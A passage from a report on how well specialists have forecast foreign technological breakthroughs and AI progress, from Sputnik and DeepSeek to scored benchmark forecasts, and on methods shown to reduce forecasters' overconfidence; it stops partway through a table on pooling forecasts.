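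President Eisenhower discounted these warnings. He wanted a scientific satellite that would not delay the military missile program, and in 1955 his administration chose a Navy rocket that would be ready a year later than the Army's. According to NASA's introduction to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (1957), the administration had expected the launch but not the extent of public concern. Ryan and Keeley doubt that more precise intelligence would have changed Eisenhower's course. As CIA historians defending the CIA, they had some interest in that conclusion, but Eisenhower's remarks before and after the launch support it.

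### A glider, a phone chip and two AI models

In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a weapon that flew around the world in low orbit and then released a glider toward a target in China. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called it "very close" to a Sputnik moment. Specialists already knew that the Soviet Union had deployed a missile in the late 1960s that could attack from orbit, and that China had been flight-testing gliders since 2014. But there seems to be no published forecast that China would combine the two technologies. The newspaper's sources said the test had surprised US intelligence.

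In September 2021 the secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, spoke publicly about the danger of Chinese strikes from orbit. China's tests had already taken place in July and August, so his warning counts as a forecast only if he did not know about them.

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The chip's "7-nanometer" process was more advanced than US export controls were meant to allow. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China when the phone went on sale and later told Congress that she was upset. Specialists had several warnings. In a letter of December 2020 that became public, SMIC's co-chief executive wrote that the company had finished developing the process and could begin trial production in April 2021. In July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights reported finding a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine.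 On 12 July 2023 Reuters reported that research firms expected Huawei to return to 5G phones by the end of the year, using chips made by SMIC. The phone went on sale seven weeks later.

Well-placed people were much further off about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In spring 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said China was possibly two years behind the leading American AI companies. In May Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the American lead at two or three years. By Schmidt's estimate, a Chinese company would have matched the best American model of May 2024 in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek's V3 did about as well as that model on standard tests in December 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, released on 20 January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, whose preview had come out four months earlier.

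Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that in late 2022 some experts put the US lead at three years or more. These figures all estimate the lag at the time, so using them to predict dates assumes that the lag would stay constant. Many people used them this way, and their predictions were off by more than a year.

DeepSeek itself had given better notice of R1 in November 2024, when it released a preview, published test results close to those of o1-preview, and promised to release the model openly.

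In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the press compared with Sputnik and DeepSeek. Thorbecke (2026), in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, made the first comparison, and Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, asked whether the second was apt. According to O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, K3 came first in one ranking of coding ability, and the head of the company that runs the ranking said it might be the biggest release of the year. Analysts in Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought it could cut the American lead to weeks.

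By the time K3 came out, few experts would have called such a model impossible. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that Chinese models might be only months behind. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had come out a month before K3, and software developers were already saying it worked almost as well as the top American models. But no prominent forecaster seems to have predicted when the gap would shrink to weeks.

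In one Chinese forecast from that January, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. K3 topped one coding ranking, but that isn't overtaking, so the result does not settle the forecast, which runs until at least 2029.

### Breakthroughs that never came

A list made up only of shocks contains no false alarms. Three well-known ones show what is missing.

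In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The aircraft was actually a new bomber with ordinary jet engines. Eisenhower told reporters that month that there was no reliable evidence for the story. In 1961 the Soviets did fly a bomber with a working reactor on board, but the reactor did not drive the engines. The United States canceled its own nuclear aircraft program that year, after spending about $1 billion.

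In 1977 the same magazine reported that the Soviets were developing a particle beam that could destroy missile warheads. Its main source was George Keegan, who had just retired as head of Air Force intelligence, and the evidence included satellite photographs of a site in Kazakhstan. President Carter said publicly that he saw no sign of a Soviet breakthrough. After the Cold War, American visitors learned that the site had been used to test nuclear rocket engines.

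Japan's Fifth Generation project was different because the rival government itself announced the breakthrough it was seeking. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year program to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Foreign observers treated these goals as a forecast. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan might come to dominate computing, and the American and British governments started large programs of their own. Japanese engineers built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers improved so fast that few customers wanted specialized ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

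### The tally

| Case | Judged possible beforehand? | Inside the stated time? | Reaction expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | yes | yes, for capability; nobody forecast the launch itself | by CIA officials, not by the president |
| Chinese orbital glider, 2021 | only its parts | no published date | no forecast known |
| Huawei's phone chip, 2023 | yes | yes | no forecast known |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | yes, but later | no, more than a year earlier than leading figures implied | no forecast known |
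| Kimi K3, 2026 | yes | no published date | no forecast known |
| Soviet nuclear bomber, reported 1958 | yes | no, it never flew | not applicable |
| Soviet beam weapon, reported 1977 | yes | no, it never entered service | not applicable |
| Japan's Fifth Generation, begun 1982 | yes | no, it missed its main goals by 1992 | not applicable |

Specialists judged four of the five real shocks possible (80%). Two (40%) happened within a forecast time, though one of these counts only because a forecast of when the capability would exist is accepted. Officials are known to have expected the reaction in one case (20%). With only five cases, these figures are very uncertain. Their 95% intervals are 28% to 99%, 5% to 85%, and about 1% to 72%, respectively. Including the Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Chinese bomb of 1964 would add two events that specialists thought possible but whose timing they forecast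 badly.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the cases are independent and drawn at random. The two AI releases are not independent, since both undermined the belief that chip export controls would keep China well behind. The split between five real shocks and three false alarms is uninformative, because it depends on which cases people remember.

The tally supports the fairly modest conclusion that specialists are usually surprised more by the timing of a development than by the development itself. For AI, the evidence is two model releases and, more loosely, one chip.

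### Who was surprised

When a newspaper reports that a foreign advance surprised Washington, it may mean the analysts, the leaders or the public. Sputnik, in 1957, mostly surprised the public. Allen Dulles had summarized NIE 11-5-57 for the National Security Council on 18 July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on its meetings. A few senior members of Congress had also been told of the satellite estimate, but most had not. Over the previous two years the CIA had briefed one congressional committee on Soviet missiles five times and another three times, and its records of those briefings do not mention the estimate. After the launch William Minshall, an Ohio congressman who was almost certainly not among those told, accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch".

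Secrecy explains only part of this. The Soviets had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites, and in the summer of 1957 one of their scientists told the press it would happen in the next few months. Scoville also blamed his own side, saying in 1961 that his analysts had "guessed right, but still did not succeed" because they had few hard facts with which to persuade anyone. *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57* supports him on missiles, as it concedes that future Soviet production could be judged only by what seemed feasible and reasonable.

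Investors in 2025 were slow in the same way. DeepSeek published R1 on a Monday, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% the following Monday, erasing almost $600 billion in market value. The technical facts about R1 had been public for a week by then, and those about V3 for a month, but more people started paying attention over the weekend. On the Sunday, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment."

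The 2021 glider seems to have been the opposite case, which surprised even the specialists. Kimi K3 was probably a mixture of the two. Chow writes that the narrowing of the gap surprised many in Washington, and he quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US–China competition in AI at the American Enterprise Institute: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." But the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted by O'Brien, called the response an overreaction much like the one to DeepSeek.

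A minister surprised by a foreign technology should ask to see what the analysts wrote before blaming them, because the remedy depends on whether they foresaw it. If they had a good estimate that she never read, she needs a better briefing, and telling them to widen their ranges would only make the next estimate less useful. If they had no such estimate, or had one with the wrong date, their ranges were probably too narrow.

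### The selection problem

People call an event a Sputnik moment because it shocked them, and an event is more likely to shock them if experts had thought it improbable. A list of such events therefore makes even perfectly calibrated experts look worse than they are.

Suppose forecasters give 100 possible foreign advances a 10% chance and another 100 a 70% chance, and exactly 10 of the first group and 70 of the second happen. The press calls five of the 10 unlikely events Sputnik moments, but only two of the 70 likely ones. A critic who studies only those seven events finds that forecasters gave five of them just a 10% chance. The average Brier score on those seven is 0.60, which is very poor. On all 200 it is 0.15, the best possible with those probabilities.

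The label "Sputnik moment" is also unreliable. In *Bad Idea*, the Washington think tank CSIS complains that pundits declare one every few years, seemingly more often lately, and usually misunderstand what happened in 1957. If they apply the label to whatever alarms them, the list of Sputnik moments measures alarm more than technical surprise.

People rarely call an advance a technological shock if it arrives on schedule. In 2012 the Chinese government said its BeiDou navigation satellites would cover the world by about 2020, and it launched the last one in June 2020. It also planned to finish a space station by about 2022 and did so that year. Few people remember that the forecasters who believed these plans were right.

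A second bias works in the experts' favor. After a shock, historians search the files for warnings, and with enough analysts writing enough reports, they will usually find one. The Reuters story about Huawei is a good forecast, but it would be stronger evidence of foresight if someone had also counted the forecasts from that summer that Huawei could not get such chips. Page's champagne bet has the same weakness, because nobody has recorded how many CIA officers lost bets on satellites that didn't fly.

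Both biases disappear if the scorer collects forecasts first and looks up the outcomes afterward, as Miller did with the nuclear estimates. Nobody seems to have done this for foreign technological breakthroughs in general. Until someone does, the famous cases are useful for learning how forecasts go wrong, but not for estimating how often an analyst's own forecasts will.

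## How expert forecasts of AI progress have scored

Since 2021 several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and scored them once the answers were known. They fixed their questions in advance, which avoids the selection problem that affects any list of Sputnik moments. Almost all the questions are about the best AI system in the world, so they don't cover how far a rival lags behind the leader.

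### Test scores and a mathematics medal

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on several benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored about 50%. On a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering, they expected about 70% and the best system reached 67%.

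The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results of a larger tournament, on threats to humanity, that the institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI and climate or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to each of four AI results that later happened.

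| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each group's figure is treated as one forecast, the specialists have a Brier score of 0.58 on these four results and the superforecasters 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. But the same advances in language models produced all four results, so the four misses should count as little more than one.

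Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, though not enough to beat the trend rule.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Adjusting the hydrogen forecasts on the assumption that experts underestimate technology, as they had with AI, would have made them less accurate.

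### One-year forecasts with ranges

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and between 111 and 149 did so on each question. Epoch AI published the scores in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

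| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
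| combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

Average coverage was 77%, close to the 80% that respondents intended. It was 81% on the five benchmarks and 65% on the two questions about money and public opinion, so respondents were roughly calibrated on test scores and overconfident on the other two questions. These figures come from more than 900 ranges but only seven outcomes, so the contrast is suggestive at best. The OSWorld coverage may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised that result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

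The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents assumed it would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew about 4.8 times. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, no better than guessing. Many who doubted the weapons rating would rise argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. Under OpenAI's definition, however, a model could also qualify by giving real help to someone with only basic training, and its models did.

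### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, superforecasters and members of the public.

The early forecasts of test scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were much too low. The survey closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score of 33%. But a reader pointed out that the test set held only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different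 ones, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The 14% forecast amounted to about two problems, so it missed by about three, which is a small number for judging anyone's view of AI programming.

The evaluation organization METR uses a measure that leaves more room for improvement. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the panel that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

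METR's own staff did better on a related question. The prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* quotes an informal poll in which about a dozen of them gave a 68% chance that the horizon at 50% reliability would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. On 20 November METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon has therefore passed 16 hours, and it could still pass 32 this month.

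Extending a trend was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, but forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025. At that rate of doubling, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, a quarter of the actual figure. METR now estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

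Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, set many of his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he gives this as a main reason for his misses.

### Famous mathematics problems

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. That was about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, which was made less than two years before the event.

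Others were closer but still far off. LEAP's *Wave 2* put a similar question to 277 experts in August and September 2025, and counted a solution in which AI gave substantial help. Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives their answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's own forecast was 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to expect it so soon, and when he said so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right on this question, though his 2024 estimate of China's lag had been badly wrong.

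Todd also underestimated how fast scores on the FrontierMath test would rise. He forecast a top score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but the top score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but it turned out to be small.

### Company heads and fast forecasters

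The clearest cases of forecasts that were too fast are dated claims by prominent people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small website that grades such claims. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11. The one that came true was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. It marks these four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI replacing radiologists by 2021
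- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

One in five is a poor record, but the site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often company heads are right in general. The figure also depends on wording, since Altman's claim could be true or false depending on how much work an agent must do to have "joined the workforce". Some of the boldest claims cannot be scored yet. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying that AI will be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, which gives him until the end of next year.

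Todd estimates that things company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had a reason to favor the finding that the optimists were nearly right, but other evidence points the same way. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's co-writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

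Even these forecasters underestimated AI revenue. According to Todd, they predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion in July. Panelists also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. So there is little sign that the panels overestimated how quickly AI would be deployed. Most forecasters did not expect large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared. The claims that overshot were about AI replacing people rather than about AI sales.

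On the AI questions scored so far, superforecasters usually underestimated the pace of progress the most, specialists underestimated it by less, and company heads overestimated it. That order may already be changing. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median specialist. So superforecasters' current dates may not be too late, even though their 2022 dates were.

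### Outside the range, or near its early end

A stated range can show whether a forecast that was too late was also overconfident. An 80% range of dates runs from the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening to the date by which she gives it a 90% chance. If the event happened before the range began, she had given less than a 10% chance to its happening that early. If it happened within the range but before her median date, she had given that between 10% and 50%. The same test works for forecasts of scores.

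The four AI results in the 2022 tournament can be read this way if each percentage is taken as the chance of a result at least that good. Both groups gave all four results less than a 50% chance, so their central estimates were too low. The specialists gave three of the four more than 10%, so an 80% range would have contained those three and missed only the olympiad medal. Their ranges were nearly wide enough, and their main fault was directional bias. The superforecasters gave only one result more than 10%, so their ranges were also too narrow. These are group figures, so they don't show how any one person did, and the four results are not independent.

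On the mathematics problems, Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, so his 80% range would have begun after that date, more than a year after the event. The panel's experts gave 20% by 2030. That figure doesn't show whether they gave at least 10% by September 2026, so it's unclear whether their range would have missed the event. The researchers' median of 2054 was far too late, but it doesn't show whether they were overconfident, since someone with that median can still give 15% to the next two years. Todd also gave ranges for five other forecasts. Three contained the outcome, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

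In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified and revenue were both off, but the respondents' ranges were too narrow only on revenue. The median for SWE-Bench Verified was seven points too high, and 87% of the ranges contained the result. The median for revenue was about half the outcome, and 42% of the ranges missed it.

Ranges that people give in conversation are often far too narrow. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, about nine months later. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected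 in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared new models with human forecasts from 2024. However, a contest with live opponents gave a result similar to the institute's. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce, although professionals took the top four individual places.

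If parity came in 2026 and both men meant 80% ranges, which is a guess, Silver's interval score is about 95 and Cowen's is between 1 and 4 (lower is better). Silver's range would have contained the event if it had been about three times as wide, or if it had been nine years earlier at the same width. One case isn't enough to tell which change he should have made.

### No score yet for human-level AI

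Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI by its outcome, because none has come due. Most older predictions were also informal, had vague targets and were not tracked, according to a review by Sarma and colleagues that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. The review cites an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" and from past failures.

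The record is a series of surveys whose forecast dates changed, rather than a set of scored forecasts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results from 2,778 researchers, who gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

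A change in a forecast can be evidence of bias, though it is not a score. A well-calibrated forecaster doesn't expect her next revision to make the date earlier, because if she did, she would move it now. A long run of revisions in that direction therefore suggests that the earlier dates were too late. The 13-year jump is only one revision, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the jump could also be a sensible response to news. Its size is a better reason for doubt, since 13 years is a large revision to make after one year.

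The researchers' answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. The same people gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than their 50% date for every task. Sarma and colleagues note that wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

If machines outperform humans at every task in 2029, that will be 18 years before the researchers' 2023 median forecast of 2047, but within their 80% range, which starts in 2027. The median would have been wrong, but that would not show that the researchers were overconfident. A policy built around 2047 would still have failed, so a minister needs to know the year by which the researchers saw a 10% chance, as well as the median.

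In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that human-level AI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 50% chance that the date falls between 2039 and 2065. The question asks when most panelists will agree that such AI exists, so the forecasts can be scored, but the panel is partly predicting its own later judgment. When the panel began, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misreported answers to the same kind of question. It treated predictions of what panelists would later say as their own probabilities of the event, and was corrected after readers noticed.

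Forecasters who expect advanced AI soon have moved their dates both later and earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. By August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human researchers at AI research before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written with Kokotajlo in November, puts that milestone in 2027. The reason given was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. The milestones are not identical, but the dates moved a lot for one year.

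Forecasts from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, swung in the same way. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives later dates because progress that year had not been unusually fast. A later Redwood post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, explains that several models in a row had since beaten its author's expectations. The 2025 survey was still open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the median forecast for FrontierMath went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it. Forecasters are right to update on news, but when their dates shift with each new model, a single estimate is a poor guide to what they will think in six months.

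### Why good short-run scores may not carry over

There is only weak evidence so far that people who do well on short-range questions also have more trustworthy long-range views. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Some people with long timelines expect fast progress on benchmarks but think benchmarks measure less than they seem to.

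The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, where 1 is a human expert's score. The forecast was excellent, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that AI could now do an expert's research job. The benchmark's tasks come with clear goals and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Todd made the opposite mistake about mathematics by trusting the test too little.

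Tests also become less useful for measuring progress over time. The best model scored about 43% on MMLU when researchers introduced it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, so forecasting MMLU scores now would reveal almost nothing about progress. GPT-4 could also guess missing answer choices from the test 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the questions in training. OSWorld's organizers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that the survey covered.

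*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. Costa collected records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon, too few to test whether one predicts the other. Of the 71 measurements he counted as substantive, 52 (73%) came from the same METR program, so errors in that program would affect most of them.

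He also compared the two versions of METR's test on seven systems that had been tested on both. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series without adjusting for this will see progress speed up partly because the test changed. With seven systems the figure is uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from just over 2-fold to about 2.6-fold.

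None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample has a METR time horizon, the best public measure of how fast AI is improving. This is the gap in his record that matters most for estimating a rival's timeline, because DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An analyst who wants to place a Chinese model on METR's curve therefore has to infer its position from other tests.

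## What has been shown to reduce overconfidence

Analysts can reduce overconfidence by forecasting differently or by correcting their numbers afterward. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on political questions that closed within about a year and on quizzes about facts. They did not test forecasts of when a foreign state would have a new weapon or AI system, so applying the results to those forecasts takes some guesswork.

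### Brief training

One remedy takes two minutes. Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text to read before his survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. In the text he explained that earlier participants had been badly overconfident, showed a graph of their answers against the truth, and pointed out that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

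The officials who did the reading had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. Always answering 50% earns 0.25, so the reading closed about two-fifths of the gap between the officials' scores and that baseline. Greater caution accounted for 91% of the gain. The readers' answers were 23 points from 50% on average, compared with 28 points for the other officials. Each official took the survey only once, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

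Kelly and Mandel tested a longer remedy, the commercial online course that their 70 Canadian analysts took between two quizzes. It lasts three to four hours and includes six practice tests with prompt results. Analysts learn to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. An analyst who says she is 80% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if she is right and spinning a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her estimate. Analysts also learn to assume that an answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

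The course greatly improved the analysts' ranges, which had been too narrow. But on the true-or-false questions, where they were already underconfident, they became more so. Averaged over both kinds of question, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 21 points before the course and by 1 point after it. The gap after the course was that small only because the two remaining errors nearly canceled. The analysts who improved most on one kind of question were no more likely than others to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly lowered confidence and did little to teach analysts when to be confident. There was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from taking the quiz twice.

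An office should therefore find out whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident on the kinds of questions they answer before it pays for such a course.

### Training, teams and selection

The Good Judgment Project ran the largest experiment. Its organizers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive either no training or up to an hour of it. Trainees learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, to use statistical models where they could, and to watch for both overconfidence and excess caution.

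In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed nearly 500,000 of these forecasts, on 344 questions over three years. They compared the probabilities forecasters gave to the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence, in points |
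|---|---|---|---|
| alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved overconfidence among people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. Teamwork mostly raised accuracy, and without training, its effect on overconfidence was small enough to be due to chance. The team members met only online, for the sole purpose of forecasting well. Unlike agency representatives who negotiate the text of an estimate line by line, they had no bosses or colleagues to please.

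These volunteers had little overconfidence to begin with. Friedman's officials were about 27 points overconfident on answers of 10% and 90%, and the experiment doesn't show how much an hour of training would help people like them. Even the volunteers were overconfident when they claimed certainty, as outcomes they put at 100% happened only 84% of the time. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) traced much of this to early forecasts that people never revised. Forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

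*Developing expert political judgment*, by Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), covers four years of the tournament. The training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The organizers revised it from year to year and tested it as a package, so the results don't show which parts worked.

After the first year the organizers also put 60 of the best forecasters into five elite teams, the original "superforecasters". The table shows scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so their scores are halved here to match the rest of this report.

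| Group | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| ordinary team, trained | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.035 |

The first year's top forecasters, who were grouped into elite teams, did not slip back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if their scores had been luck. They were also better calibrated than the trained members of ordinary teams. But members of the elite teams revised far more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. No group of top forecasters went on working alone, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing good people from the benefit of putting them together.

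### Pooling forecasts

Averaging forecasts cancels some individual errors. *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, by Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), measures how much more an organizer can gain by pooling forecasts carefully. In the tournament's third year, 535 volunteers traded in a prediction market and had to state a probability whenever they placed an order. The table shows the scores, again halved, for the pooled probabilities on 113 questions.

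| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| simple average | 0.142 |
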